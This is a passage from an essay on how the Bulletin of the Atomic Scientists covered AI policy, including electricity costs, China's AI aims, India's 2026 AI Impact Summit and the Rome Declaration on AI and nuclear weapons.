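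The argument about electricity bills is stronger than the one about the technology. Hsu wrote that marketing had "vastly overrated" what AI could do, and relied on 2025 surveys in which most companies saw little return from AI. Models have improved greatly since then, so those surveys are a poor guide to what the investment will yield. But even if the technology succeeds, utilities can still spread the cost of serving a few very large customers across everyone else's bills.

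Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, one of Hsu's sources, said that Chinese policy centers on putting AI to work in factories, logistics and public services "rather than frontier models for their own sake". If she is right, an American official who cuts safety rules to beat China to the most powerful model may be competing with a country that has somewhat different aims.

The Bulletin's coverage wasn't uniformly hostile to AI's growth. The October newsletter that launched the series also promoted an article by Hsu on how a new American visa fee could severely harm AI innovation. In the anniversary issue, editorial fellow Abi Olvera called for broader research into AI's benefits as well as its risks. Goudarzi, introducing that part of the issue, noted that Ó hÉigeartaigh himself saw "nowhere near a consensus view" on what the next decade of AI would bring.

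### New Delhi and Rome

India continued the move away from Bletchley when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The five-day meeting was the first of the series in the Global South. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a shift from a conversation about existential risk in 2023 to an event centered on AI's real-world impact, organized under the themes of people, planet and progress. The starting point was less stark than that, since the governments at Bletchley had avoided the word "existential" in their declaration, but the direction is clear. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit ended with a declaration and a $200 billion boost, so money was again announced at a summit on governing AI.

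No Bulletin article on the New Delhi summit has been found. Five months after the summit, though, the magazine covered an international meeting on AI that governments had not organized. On July 16, 2026, after an assembly at the Vatican with scientists and religious leaders, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Bulletin published a report the next day, *AI for peace*, by Diaz-Maurin (2026) with John Mecklin. *AI for peace* described a warning that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The participants wanted world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races and the public to mobilize before that control disappeared.

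*Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026), written for the Catholic outlet Angelus News, quotes the signatories: "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear." The Rome declaration goes well beyond the Bletchley declaration, in which governments left out military AI. It is also much closer to the questions Lin had raised in January 2025 and to the Bulletin's original subject, which may be why the magazine covered Rome when it had apparently passed over New Delhi.

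The Nobel laureates behind the Rome Declaration could be bolder than the governments at Bletchley because they had no armies or AI industries to restrain. Their declaration binds no state, so they now need public pressure to give it any force. The organizers invite anyone to sign it on the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's page, *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*.
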